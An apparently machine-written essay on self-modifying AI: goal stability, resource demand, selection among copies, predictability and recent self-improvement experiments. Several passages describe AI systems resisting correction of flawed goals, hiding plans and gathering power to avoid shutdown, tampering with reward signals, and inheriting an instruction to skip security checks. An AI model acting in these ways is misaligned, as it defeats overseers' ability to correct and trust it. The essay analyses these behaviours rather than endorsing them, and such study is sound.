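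A small penalty for each check changes this. If the penalty is a millionth of the utility of success, the fifth check reduces the AI's doubt from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-6}$ and is still worth making. The sixth would reduce it by less than $10^{-6}$, so the AI stops. A designer who wants an AI to leave resources alone therefore has to give it a reason not to use them, as well as a target it can reach.

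A modest goal can also create unlimited demand for resources if it has no end date. An AI whose only goal is to keep one room at 19 degrees for as long as possible needs very little power at any moment, but any extra energy would let it continue for longer. With a 100-watt heater and a way to turn the entire mass of the Sun into energy, it could keep the room warm for about $6 \times 10^{37}$ years, and a second star of the same mass would double that time.

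## Whether goals survive repeated self-modification

An AI with enough energy to heat a room for $6 \times 10^{37}$ years will do so only if it still has that goal after all its rewrites. Omohundro expects goals to last because a system chooses its successors by the goals it has now. Suppose a chess program expects to win 900 of its next 1,000 games, and considers a rewrite that would make it care only about poker. The successor might get everything it wanted, but it would win no chess games. The present program counts only chess wins, so it compares 900 with 0 and rejects the rewrite.

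A system that aims to win games would accept a faster search routine that raised its expected number of wins to 950. If the argument works, self-improvement could change almost everything about a system except its goal. But the argument works only for agents that evaluate their successors in a particular way.

### How an agent values its successor

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent that picks two things at every step: an action to take in the world, and the policy or utility function it will use at the next step. Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, with a discount factor of $\gamma$.

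A *hedonistic* agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. If $u_k$ is its function at step $k$, then at step $t$ it tries to maximise the expected value of

$$\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{k+1}$$

An *ignorant* agent evaluates the whole future with its present utility function $u_t$, but assumes that its present policy will keep choosing its actions even if it modifies itself. A *realistic* agent also evaluates the future with $u_t$, but correctly predicts that its successor will follow the successor's own policy.

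Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. Because of a bug, it can also type a command that replaces its utility function with the constant 1. Suppose it wins 60% of its games, $\gamma$ is 0.9 per game, and a successor with the constant function would stop trying and lose every game. If the change takes effect after the present game, the agents calculate these values:

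| Agent | Keep the chess goal | Switch to the constant | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.6 | Keeps the goal |

Only the realistic agent has a reason to keep its goal. The ignorant agent sees no difference between keeping its goal and switching, so it might switch by accident or damage itself in some other way.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every successor it actually creates will also act optimally by the original utility function. Their proof considers one rewrite at a time. If a possible successor would act suboptimally after some observation, its expected utility is lower than that of keeping the current optimal policy, because the agent gives every observation a probability above zero. An optimal policy therefore chooses only optimal successors,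 and the same reasoning applies to the next rewrite.

An earlier paper, *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), shows that agents that modify themselves only for a strict gain never change their utility function or discount rate. An impatient agent would then stay impatient, which affects how far it would expand. Everitt and colleagues drop the requirement of a strict gain, so their agent may make changes that do no harm. For example, it could adopt a different utility function that leads to the same choices. Its successor's policy could also be terrible in situations that never arise.

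The argument that goals survive self-modification assumes that neither the utility function nor the environment's behaviour depends on what the agent is like inside. This assumption can fail. A trading partner who can read the agent's code might deal only with systems that value keeping promises. An agent that wants paperclips could then get more of them by giving its successor a second goal of keeping promises.

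### Keeping a goal that is wrong

A realistic agent also preserves any mistake in its original goal. If its designers try to fix the mistake, the agent has a reason to resist, because the corrected version would do worse by its current goal. Armstrong (2015) notes in *Motivated Value Selection* that an AI with most sets of values would act to prevent further changes to them. He thinks the problem is worse for an AI that learns its values while it operates, because its current values have many chances to influence what it learns. Everitt and colleagues add that such an AI may turn itself into one that no longer learns values.

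The agent may remove other parts of its design for similar reasons. Exploration usually lowers expected utility as judged by the agent's current beliefs, so a realistic agent may rewrite itself to stop exploring. Stopping could save it from the destruction that Cohen and colleagues predict for agents that keep trying everything, but it would also leave the agent with whatever false beliefs it had at the time.

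### Why different goals would stay different

Everitt and colleagues' theorem holds for any starting utility function. A realistic agent that starts with the goal of winning at chess keeps that goal, and so does one that starts with the goal of proving theorems. Neither has a reason to adopt the other's goal, and more intelligence only makes each better at protecting its own. A feature like this is called a *reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, meaning that it can take several values and a system with any one of them would choose to keep it.

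Whatever its goals, a self-improving system has a reason to correct an error in its arithmetic once it finds one. If it thinks 7 × 8 is 54, it will make mistakes whether it is trying to win at chess or prove theorems. Self-improvement could therefore make systems more alike in their abilities while leaving their goals as different as they were at the start.

This applies to systems that already have a definite goal. A system with inconsistent preferences, like the fruit trader, has no single ranking to judge a successor by. Its goals could change a lot in its early rewrites and become fixed only once they were consistent.

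### The Simpleton Gambit

*Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) tests self-modifying agents with an offer called the Simpleton Gambit. The agent gets maximum utility if it agrees to become a "simpleton" that takes the same action at every later step.

LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Simpleton Gambit* concludes that a utility maximiser would accept the gambit. Whether an agent would trade its goal for an easier one depends on which utility function it uses to judge the offer. Heinisch, in *Universal agents and utility functions*, considers an agent that adds up its utility at each moment, as measured by the function it has at that moment. This agent accepts if the later gains outweigh the loss measured by its present function. An agent that judges its whole history by its final utility function always accepts. A commenter on the post describes an agent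 that judges the future by its present function, while knowing that it will act on a different one after the change. This is essentially Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent, and it refuses the trade.

The commenter gives a small example of how such an agent deals with a change it can't prevent. The agent chooses A or B twice. By its present goal, the sequence AA is worth 10, BB 1, BA 0 and AB −1. Between the two choices, a program will alter its goal so that AB is worth 10 and AA −1. An agent that overlooks this picks A, and its altered self then picks B, which is the worst outcome by the original goal. An agent that foresees the change starts with B. Its altered self then picks B again, for an outcome worth 1 instead of −1. If it could stop the program, it would sacrifice up to 9 units of value to do so.

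Even a realistic agent should accept the gambit if the offer is good by its present goal. Suppose a chess agent expects to win 60 of its next 100 games, and someone offers to win all 100 on its behalf if it gives up the ability to act. If a false offer would leave it with no wins, it should accept when it is more than 60% sure that the offer is genuine. If the offer turns out to be false, the agent will win no games and be unable to reverse its decision, even though it used its original goal in every calculation.

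### Reward tampering

A system can also keep its goal but stop doing what its designers wanted. Everitt and colleagues point out that their theorem doesn't rule out the chess agent altering the chess program so that it reports a win after every game. If the agent's utility function is the reward it receives, this maximises its utility without changing that function.

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study this with a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations before it receives them. An agent that maximises reward uses the box to give itself a reward of 1 at every step. It does so at the latest once its probability that the box exists exceeds

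$$\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward it expects without the box. For an average of 0.6, this is about 71%. An agent with a goal defined by its observations uses the box to fake the observations that count as success. One that wants to predict its observations correctly makes them predictable. The only agent of the kinds they test that doesn't constantly use the box is one that wants knowledge, because faked observations would teach it nothing about the rest of the world.

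After that, the reward maximiser has little left to do except protect the arrangement. Ring and Orseau next let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, where the only possible replacement for the agent is a simpleton that receives no reward, they show that the best reward-maximising agent acts exactly like one that aims only to keep its code intact. So two reward maximisers built for different jobs could converge on the same behaviour.

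*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that the prospect of tampering could affect an agent's behaviour long before it tampers with anything. An agent that expects to be able to tamper one day has a reason to stay in operation until then. If it thinks people would shut it down for trying, it also has a reason to hide its plans and gather enough power to carry them out safely.

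All of this assumes that the system wants the reward signal itself. A system trained with rewards for chess wins might instead want the wins. It would then have no reason to fake its reward, just as the realistic agent has no reason to adopt a constant utility function. Predicting the system's long-run behaviour requires knowing which goal it has, but systems with either goal can behave identically as long as they cannot tamper with the reward.

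### Agents that make small mistakes

Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent always picks the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, ask what happens if its choices are only nearly best. Their agent may take any action whose expected discounted utility is within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum, and choosing a successor counts as part of an action. By step $t$, the expected utility it loses from that point on can be as large as

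$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

up to a constant factor. The second term is the most utility that any agent could collect from then on, so the agent can eventually become useless by its original goal.

The growth comes from discounting. Suppose the permitted error is $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and the discount factor is $\gamma = 0.9$, so an agent can collect at most 10 from any point. At the start, choosing a successor that would collect nothing from step 67 onwards loses only $10 \times 0.9^{66} \approx 0.0096$ in present value, so the agent may choose it. At step 67 the loss is the full 10. An agent that makes errors of the same size but can't rewrite itself would still be within 0.01 of the best at that point. A more patient agent, with $\gamma = 0.99$, could fail in the same way by step 918.

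Other imperfections don't grow. Suppose an agent always chooses perfectly, but its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step. With $\gamma = 0.9$ it loses at most 0.2 out of 10, however many times it rewrites itself. If instead its beliefs are wrong by a similar amount, it loses at most about 1.65. In both cases the fault stays the same size because the agent keeps picking the successor that is best by its slightly faulty standards. The same is true of an agent that discounts the future too fast.

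Tětek and colleagues stress that these are worst cases, and that an actual agent might deteriorate far more slowly. They also assume that the agent can make any change to itself at any time and that nobody corrects it. The worst case still matters for a system that runs without a time limit, because a guarantee that lasts only 67 steps is of little use to it. In their result, the agent deteriorates because it gives too little weight to the distant future to avoid every bad successor, not because it relies on a misleading test. This differs from the drift in which a test score rises while true ability falls.

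### Goals that are meant to change

A designer might want an AI to revise its goal as it learns, as people do. The AI could start with a goal such as "reduce suffering, and keep improving this goal in its own spirit". Each version would then write the next version's goal, and small misreadings could add up.

Whether goals survive repeated self-modification depends on how quickly the revisions shrink, just as a system's total gain in capability depends on how quickly its successive gains shrink. Suppose we could measure the distance between two goals, which is itself a hard problem. If the first revision moves the goal by 1 unit and each later one moves it half as far as the one before, the goal stays within 2 units of where it began. If revision $n$ moves it by $1/n$ units instead, it can drift any distance.

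Even in the favourable case, a goal can become approximately stable late in the process without staying close to what anyone intended at the beginning. After ten revisions, all the remaining ones together can move the goal by less than 0.002 units, so the tenth version can expect its goal to survive almost unchanged. But the people who wrote the original goal might consider a total change of 2 units much too large.

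### The arithmetic of rare errors

An agent with perfect judgement could still lose its goal through a copying error. Suppose each rewrite has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the goal, independently of the others. The chance that the goal survives is about 37% after a million rewrites and 0.005% after ten million, and it continues to shrink towards zero. A smaller constant risk would only delay the loss.

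A shrinking risk can have a completely different result. If the chance of corruption at rewrite $n$ is $0.01/n^2$, the first rewrite is ten thousand times as dangerous as in the previous example. But the chance that the goal survives every rewrite, forever, is

$$\prod_{n=1}^{\infty}\left(1-\frac{0.01}{n^2}\right)=\frac{\sin(0.1\pi)}{0.1\pi}\approx 0.98$$

If the errors are independent and none is certain, the goal has some chance of lasting forever exactly when the risks add up to a finite total. A risk of $0.01/n$ at the $n$th rewrite has an infinite total, so the goal is sure to be lost eventually. However, its chance of survival is still about 87% after a million rewrites and falls to half after about $10^{30}$.

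### What error correction can and can't protect

A system can reduce the risk of losing its goal by storing several copies and restoring any that differ from the majority. If it keeps three copies, and each rewrite has an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting each copy, the goal is at risk only when at least two copies are corrupted in the same rewrite. The chance of that is about $3 \times 10^{-12}$ per rewrite, or about three in a million over a million rewrites.

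Each additional pair of copies cuts the risk by a large factor, so the number of copies only has to grow as the logarithm of $n$ for the risk at the $n$th rewrite to shrink like $1/n^2$. Even at that slow rate, a machine with fixed memory eventually runs out of room for another copy, and from then on the risk per rewrite stays constant.

If energy is finite too, random copying errors are a poor reason to expect a careful system to lose its goal, although they would be decisive in a machine with a permanent power supply and unlimited time. Krauss and Starkman calculate that nobody could ever process more than about $1.35 \times 10^{120}$ bits, so no system could make more rewrites than that. With 45 copies, the chance that a majority fail in one round is about $4 \times 10^{-126}$, so the total risk over $1.35 \times 10^{120}$ rounds is less than one in 100,000.

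The calculation depends on the copies failing independently. A bug in the program that compares them could ruin all 45 at once. The copies could also stay intact while their meaning changed. Suppose the stored goal is "win chess games", and a successor with a new model of the world counts any game as a win if the screen displays "you win" afterward. So a rule against rewriting the code for a system's goals, like the one in Nivel and colleagues' design, may not be enough to preserve those goals.

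Faults that don't lower the system's score can also escape correction. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on Hyperagents, a system in which one AI agent rewrites both a second agent and its own method of improvement. The experimenters planted tasks that used unverified security certificates, and the improving agent then added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further improvement on clean tasks. Pu and colleagues also report little evidence so far that systems repair inherited faults of this kind. A fault in a goal could pass from version to version in the same way, although the fault in this experiment was in an instruction rather than a goal.

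### Whether the rewriting stops

The total risk also depends on how many times the system rewrites itself. By the ceiling theorem, a system that starts with a score of 60 out of 100 and accepts only rewrites that raise its score by at least a tenth of a point can rewrite itself at most 400 times. If each rewrite has a one-in-a-million risk of losing the system's goal, the total risk is at most 0.04%.

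A system that takes the risk into account has a guarantee even without a minimum gain. Let $q_n$ be its quality by the original goal after rewrite $n$, and $p_n$ the chance that this rewrite corrupts the goal. If a corrupted successor is worth nothing, the system should accept the rewrite only when

$$(1-p_n)\,q_n > q_{n-1}$$

Multiplying these conditions together for all the rewrites so far gives

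$$(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n) > \frac{q_0}{q_n} \ge \frac{60}{100}$$

The left side is the chance that the goal is still intact, so that chance never falls below 60%, however many rewrites the system makes. A system that starts at 99 has at least a 99% chance of keeping its goal, because it has so little to gain that it should accept only very safe changes. The guarantee fails if the system underestimates the risk, which seems most likely when it uses a new method of self-improvement.

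The system may also keep rewriting itself after it stops improving, if it accepts successors with equal scores or has to adapt to a changing environment. Noise could even change the goal of a system that never rewrites itself, because a finite Markov chain in which any bits can flip eventually visits every state.

### Selection among copies

A system that makes many copies of itself also faces selection pressure. If the copies vary, and some variants make more copies than others, those variants become more common whether or not anyone wants them to. Suppose one copy in a million has a fault that makes its line grow by 1% more each year than the others. After about 1,400 years, half of all the copies will have the fault.

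*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) analyses a version of this problem in a market where firms use machines whose software divides their output between new machines and goods for people. Each new machine inherits the software of the machine that built it, with occasional small errors. A machine that devotes slightly too much output to building machines multiplies faster, so its software tends to spread.

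Prices can prevent this if buyers know exactly what software each machine runs. Self-promoting machines then sell for less, firms use fewer of them, and their lines die out. But if buyers can observe only an imperfect signal of what a machine produces, even a very accurate one, the efficient outcome is no longer stable. In the only stable outcome, machines make only more machines and people get no goods.

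This small imperfection has a large effect because tiny changes are disproportionately hard to detect. Suppose a deviation of size $d$ speeds up a machine's reproduction by $d$, while the lower price slows it by $100d^2$. A deviation of 0.1 gains 0.1 and loses 1, so the market removes it, but a deviation of 0.001 gains 0.001 and loses only 0.0001, so it spreads. Once it is common, another small deviation can build on it.

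Selection could therefore make goals converge even though each agent, left to itself, would keep its own. The survivors would be the agents whose software led them to make more copies of it. This effect would be most important once all the available matter and energy were in use, because one lineage could then grow only by taking resources from others.

The machines in Ely and Szentes's model don't plan, though. A patient agent that wants paperclips can see that making them now would let its rivals outgrow it, so it can put everything into copying itself until the competition is over and make the paperclips afterwards. It would then grow as fast as an agent that valued only copying, so selection wouldn't favour either. An agent could also inspect its copies and remove any with altered goals. Both options need reliable foresight, and inspection is easier for a single system that controls all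 its copies than for thousands of competing firms.

### The claim that hardware's needs would win

A more sweeping argument, *substrate-needs convergence*, applies selection to the parts of a single system. A self-maintaining AI has to keep replacing its components and code. According to this argument, variants that happen to make their own survival or replacement more likely will accumulate. Over a long enough time, the system will then create the conditions its hardware needs, such as temperatures or chemicals that people can't survive, whatever its original goal was. Its control mechanisms couldn't prevent this, because they can't detect every effect its parts have on the world.

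The obvious objection is that error correction could prevent selection. Selection needs variations that persist across generations, and a system that checks every new part against a reference copy can remove nearly all of them. With 45 reference copies, random changes to the code would almost certainly never go uncorrected.

Defenders of the argument can reply that code isn't the only thing that varies. A factory built exactly to plan may still heat a river, and if the warmer water happens to help the factory last longer, checking the factory against its plans won't reveal a fault. This is a fair point about side effects, but the claim that every such system ends up serving its hardware also requires them to accumulate in one direction faster than a capable system could notice and reverse them. The reply doesn't establish that. A system whose goal required a cool river, for example, would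 have a reason to measure the temperature.

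## How much of the outcome could be predicted from outside

Three separate problems could stop an outside observer from predicting how a self-improving AI will end up. There may be no method that always gives the answer, the method may take far too long, or the observer may know too little about the AI's first program and its surroundings to apply it. A faster computer helps with a slow method but not with missing information, and neither speed nor information helps if no such method exists.

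### Rice's theorem

No program can correctly report, for every program, whether it will ever print the word "launch". Suppose such a checker existed. For any program A, we could write a program B that silently runs A and then prints "launch". B prints the word exactly when A finishes, so running the checker on B would show whether A finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for all programs.

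In 1951 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended this argument to every property of what a program computes that some programs have and others don't. No checker can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. In his 2015 paper, Yampolskiy points out that this affects any system that searches through arbitrary programs for a better version of itself, since it can't test all of them for a property such as being very intelligent. He accepts that programs designed for a specific purpose can avoid the problem. For example, it is easy to predict what a program will do if its only instruction is to print "launch". Moser and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that no automatic test recognises every improvement.

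Like Moser and colleagues' result, the theorem assumes unlimited memory, so an observer with a larger computer can still work out what a sealed machine will do. One way is to run two copies of the machine, moving the slow copy one step at a time and the fast copy two. Once both are in the cycle, the fast copy eventually lands on the same state as the slow one, which shows that the machine is repeating. In the three-bit machine from earlier, this happens when the slow copy is at step 4 and the fast one at step 8. The observer then follows the cycle once to see everything the machine will do from then on.

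For a 40-bit machine this takes less than an hour at a billion steps a second. But the observer needs more than twice the machine's memory, so nobody could do it for an AI that had already taken most of the matter within reach.

An AI's surroundings also include quantities that vary continuously, such as position. *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems* (Blanc, 2026) explains that no method can always determine whether one point in such a system leads to another. A single number with infinitely many digits can serve as unlimited memory, so the halting problem applies again. The question becomes decidable if the system is robust, meaning that any point it can reach under disturbances of every size, however small, can also be reached with none. This suggests that a little noise makes the question easier in principle, because a system can't rely on digits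 that the noise would destroy.

### The cost of working out the answer

A machine's complete description may fit on a few pages even though it has more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe. Barrett, Hunt and colleagues (2001) study simple networks of this kind in *Analysis Problems for Sequential Dynamical Systems and Communicating State Machines*. Each node stores one bit, and the nodes update one after another in a fixed order. A node's new value depends only on the number of 1s among itself and its neighbours.

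Barrett and colleagues ask whether a network that starts in one configuration ever reaches another, and whether it ever settles into one permanently. Both problems are PSPACE-complete. For a self-improving AI, the corresponding questions are whether it will ever do some particular thing and whether it will ever stop changing.

PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem's description. A PSPACE-complete problem is one of the hardest in the class, because a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for all the others, including working out who wins the board game Hex from a given position on a board of any size. Complexity theorists think it very unlikely that a fast method exists for any PSPACE-complete problem.

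The proof shows that these networks can imitate any computer whose memory is proportional to the length of its input, even if every node follows the same rule and has the same number of neighbours. Barrett and colleagues conclude that no method of prediction is likely to be more efficient than running the network. An observer can easily predict the next thousand steps by running them, but a question about the distant future, such as whether something happens within $2^{300}$ steps, can take far too long to answer this way.

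Barrett and colleagues prove that a computer can answer the same questions quickly for networks in which each node becomes 1 when at least $k$ of the bits it looks at are 1, and otherwise becomes 0. One way to see why is to give each configuration a score, which is the number of linked pairs in which both nodes are 1, minus $k-1$ for each node that is 1. Every time a node changes its value, the score rises by at least 1. With 1,000 nodes, 3,000 links and $k=2$, the score always lies between −1,000 and 3,000, so the network settles for good after at most 4,000 changes, even though it has $2^{1000}$ configurations.

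A self-improving AI resembles this easy case if every rewrite raises a bounded score by some minimum amount. An observer then has to follow only a limited number of rewrites, although finding each one may take a very long search.

The difficulty also depends on which question the observer asks. In *Complexity of the dynamics of reaction systems*, Dennunzio, Formenti and colleagues (2019) show that questions about the cycles, fixed points and reachable states of a model inspired by biochemistry range from easy to PSPACE-complete. Demaine, Hearn and colleagues (2025) show in *PSPACE-Completeness of Reversible Deterministic Systems* that prediction can also be PSPACE-complete for systems whose steps can all run backwards. For continuous systems, Blanc proves that the question is PSPACE-complete under a stronger form of robustness and some further conditions.

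These results apply to whole classes of systems. A particular system could still have a shortcut for predicting its behaviour, and nobody could tell from these results alone whether a given AI was hard to predict.

### Wolfram's conjecture

In *A New Kind of Science*, the physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible if nobody can predict it without going through almost as many steps of computation as the system itself. A pendulum that swings once a second isn't irreducible, because simple arithmetic gives its position a million seconds from now. Wolfram argues that nearly all systems whose behaviour isn't obviously simple perform equally sophisticated computations, so a predictor generally can't work out what they will do in far fewer steps, even if it knows their rules and starting state exactly.

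Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, describe this as a conjecture and find the usual definition of computational irreducibility too fragile, because a program can avoid following the system's exact path without finding a real shortcut. It could go through slightly different states, then convert the last one into the right answer. They propose a definition that allows for such near-copies, and prove that if a system meets it, no program can calculate a later state faster than by simulating the system.

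Zwirn and Delahaye show, without relying on Wolfram's conjecture, that no general-purpose simulator can run every program much faster than an ordinary one does. The possible speedup grows only as the square of the logarithm of the input's length, which is about 400 times for an input of a million symbols, ignoring constant factors. An observer with a complete copy of the AI and its inputs, and a computer a thousand times faster than the AI's, could still see a year of the AI's future in about nine hours.

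A sealed machine's behaviour can't stay irreducible forever, because the machine eventually repeats itself, and Wolfram agrees that repetitive behaviour always has a shortcut. The three-bit machine, for example, is in the same state after 1,000,002 steps as after 6. The hard part is finding out how long a machine runs before it starts repeating and which cycle it enters.

### Not knowing the starting point

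An observer may also lack information that no amount of computing would supply. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, the research group AI Impacts estimates that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk. An error the size of an atom therefore grows to the size of a disk after 12 bounces. Better measurement helps very little, since predicting 24 bounces would require an initial error more than 100 million times smaller than an atom.

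A difference of one bit in the first program can matter just as much. In the earlier two-bit example, a system that starts as 00 gets stuck there, while one that starts as 01 reaches the best program. The environment can have the same effect. If an AI learns from the news, a complete forecast of its behaviour must include a forecast of the news. According to Barrett and colleagues, even determining how sensitive their networks are to the starting configuration is intractable.

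Missing information matters only if the possibilities an observer can't tell apart lead to different answers. For example, a thousand starting programs might lead to a thousand different final programs that all play perfect checkers. An observer who didn't know which program the AI started from could still predict that its final program would never lose a game.

### Predicting the result without the moves

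Observers can often predict the outcome a capable system will reach more easily than its individual actions. Suppose someone watching Deep Blue play a 40-move game is 99% sure it will win, but considers each of 20 legal moves equally likely on every turn. Their uncertainty about its moves is $\log_2 20 \approx 4.3$ bits per turn, or about 173 bits over the game, while their uncertainty about whether it wins is only about 0.08 bits.

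*Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia Yudkowsky helped found, shows that an observer's confidence that Deep Blue will win can't come from forecasts of its moves. It describes a hypothetical player, RandomBlue, that chooses each move at random, using exactly the probabilities the observer would assign to Deep Blue's moves. The observer's forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but the observer expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose.

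A surprising move by Deep Blue should worry its opponent, because Deep Blue has probably found something better than the observer could see, whereas the same move by RandomBlue is probably a bad one chosen at random. The observer expects Deep Blue to win because it selects moves for their effect on the result, and a list of probabilities for each turn doesn't include that information.

An observer may recognise a system's methods without knowing its goal. In Arbital's example, people who found a huge alien machine with superconducting cables could infer that the cables carry electricity efficiently, whatever the electricity is for.

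In very simple settings, exact moves become predictable again. A superhuman AI can't surprise anyone at noughts and crosses, because people already know the best moves. A self-improving AI could therefore become easier to predict as it approaches a ceiling, but only on tasks with a single best action that the observer can work out.

### Vinge's wall and Bostrom's reply

Arbital named this kind of uncertainty after Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), Vinge argued that creating superhuman intelligence would soon end the human era. He described writers who tried to extrapolate technology and felt "an opaque wall across the future", beyond which events were unknowable.

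Yampolskiy's 2019 paper gives a short proof of a narrower claim, that no person can accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence. A person who could would be just as smart as the superintelligence, but a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person. The proof resembles MIRI's argument about smarter successors.

The proof overlooks that someone with a copy of the program, a pencil and unlimited time could work out each decision by hand without understanding any of it. They would predict the superintelligence correctly, but far too late to compete with it. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* makes the narrower claim that whoever writes a superhuman chess program gives up the ability to predict its exact moves "without machine aid". With that restriction, the argument is convincing for difficult tasks.

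In a 1998 discussion that Yampolskiy quotes, Bostrom replied to Vinge that he doubted the future would be unpredictable. People could foresee, for example, expansion into space, which he thought would proceed at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also thought that if several agents were competing, economic rationality would make some of their behaviour predictable. People might also narrow down the possible values of the first superintelligence, since they would be the ones to create it. Each set of values would then act as an attractor, because the AI would gradually arrange matter into the structures that contained the most of what it valued.

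Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against the view that people could understand superhuman minds at least in general terms. His intuition was still that they could not, but he found a more moderate view increasingly plausible. For example, a superhuman mind might have a conscious part no deeper than a person's but extraordinarily good intuition. He continued to defend the milder claim that progress in a superhuman world would be harder to understand than past progress.

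Yampolskiy and Bostrom disagree less than they might seem to, because Yampolskiy is mainly concerned with predicting exact actions and Bostrom with broad outcomes. Yampolskiy even says that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same instrumental goals, a stronger claim than the arguments about resource acquisition support. Bostrom's forecast of expansion depends on the AI having a use for distant resources and no equal rivals. His forecast about values also depends on the AI having the goal its creators intended and keeping it through every rewrite.

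Ruling out some outcomes is safer than predicting a single one. The physicist Michael Nielsen, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, suggests using the laws of physics to do this. Krauss and Starkman's limit on computation, for example, rules out some outcomes for every AI, whatever its goal. But the limit depends on present-day physics being right, and people in the tenth century would have judged poorly what would be impossible in the twentieth.

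Even a system that is irreducible in detail may follow simpler rules on a larger scale. Yampolskiy cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found this for some cellular automata, which are grids of cells that update by a fixed rule. They built coarser automata that reproduced the large-scale behaviour without tracking the small details. It is unknown whether a self-improving AI would have such a coarse description, but a stable goal would plausibly be part of one.

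### Several AIs that predict each other

If there is more than one AI, each may base its actions on what it expects the others to do, which can make them hard to predict. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) covers a paper by the economists Foster and Young on the impossibility of predicting rational agents.

Suppose that each day one AI guards one of two power stations and another AI raids one of them. A raid gains 3 units of energy at the large station and 1 at the small one, but nothing if the station is guarded. The two AIs can't both predict each other exactly, because a guard that predicted the raid would always be at the raided station, while a raider that predicted the guard would always go to the other one.

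Game theory still predicts how often they should make each choice. The guard should protect the large station on 75% of days, since a raid on either station then gains 0.75 units on average. The raider should go to the large station on only 25% of days, so that the guard can't do better by choosing differently. An observer who knows both goals could therefore forecast these averages, but not what either will do on a particular day. Bostrom expected economic rationality to allow this sort of prediction.

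The forecast assumes that neither AI can predict the other's random choices. If the raider uses a random number generator in its own memory, a guard with a copy of that memory could predict the next raid. Each AI then has a reason to hide its state, use noise from outside, or acquire enough computing power to simulate its rival. They can't both fully simulate each other, because each simulation would have to include the other AI's simulation.

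Even where the AIs' interests agree, an observer may be unable to predict which outcome they will reach. Two AIs that need to communicate might do equally well on either of two radio frequencies, as long as they choose the same one. The observer can expect them to settle on a shared frequency, but which one may depend on a small accident at the start.

An observer who does not interfere avoids the circle of mutual prediction, because the AIs and their environment together form one larger system, with the observer outside it. But if the observer announces a forecast of which of two actions an AI will choose, an AI that wants to prove the forecast wrong will take the other one. The same forecast could have been correct if the observer had kept it secret.

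In the table below, "in principle" assumes that the whole system is finite, closed and deterministic, and that the observer has a complete description of it and unlimited computing power.

| What the observer wants to know | In principle | In practice | Is the goal needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a sealed machine eventually stops or repeats itself | Yes | Yes | No |
| Which final state or cycle it reaches | Yes, by running it | Only if it is small or has a simple structure | The goal is not enough; the observer needs the full starting state |
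| Whether its gains on a bounded test shrink towards zero | Yes | Yes, if it never accepts a lower score, though not when | No |
| Its exact next action | Yes | Rarely, except in simple tasks | It helps but is seldom enough |
| Whether it succeeds at a task | Yes | Often, if it is clearly capable enough | Yes |
| Whether it gathers resources | Yes | Fairly well, if more resources always serve its goal | Only the type of goal |
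| What it uses the resources for | Yes | In broad terms | Yes |
| How often rivals make each choice | Yes | In simple contests | Yes, for every rival |

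## What self-improving AI systems have done in experiments

Researchers have built AI systems that repeatedly modify themselves, though under conditions far from those of a machine with unlimited time. The experiments last hours or days, people set the limits, and the AI can change only some of its parts. Some systems can rewrite their whole scaffold, while others can rewrite only the prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before each task. A few can also change a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds.

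Systems such as Gödel Agent were rewriting their own code before *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) introduced a design that keeps an archive of earlier versions. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses tests on coding tasks instead of the proofs that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine needs. A coding agent rewrites its own scaffold, and the system picks the parent of each new version from the archive. The system can return to a weaker version and try another route, which helps it get past local peaks. The agents can't change how the archive works or how the system picks parents, so part of the improvement procedure stays fixed. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes several successors, including Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a task.

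Five experiments give more direct evidence about long-run behaviour. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that rewrites the scaffold of an AI research agent. In *CoEvoBench* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), AI models improve a smaller model by changing both its scaffold and its weights. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test in which models try to invent a training method. The models in *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) rewrite only their own prompts, and the one in *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) only revises its answers.

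| Experiment | What the AI could change | Length | What judged the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srikanth and colleagues | A research agent's scaffold | 99 proposed rewrites in 8 days | Hidden data for AI research tasks |
| Xiao and colleagues | A smaller model's scaffold and weights | Up to 24 hours per run | Separate test tasks |
| Owen and Bye | The method for training a model | Thousands of dollars of computing | The gain from a recent human method |
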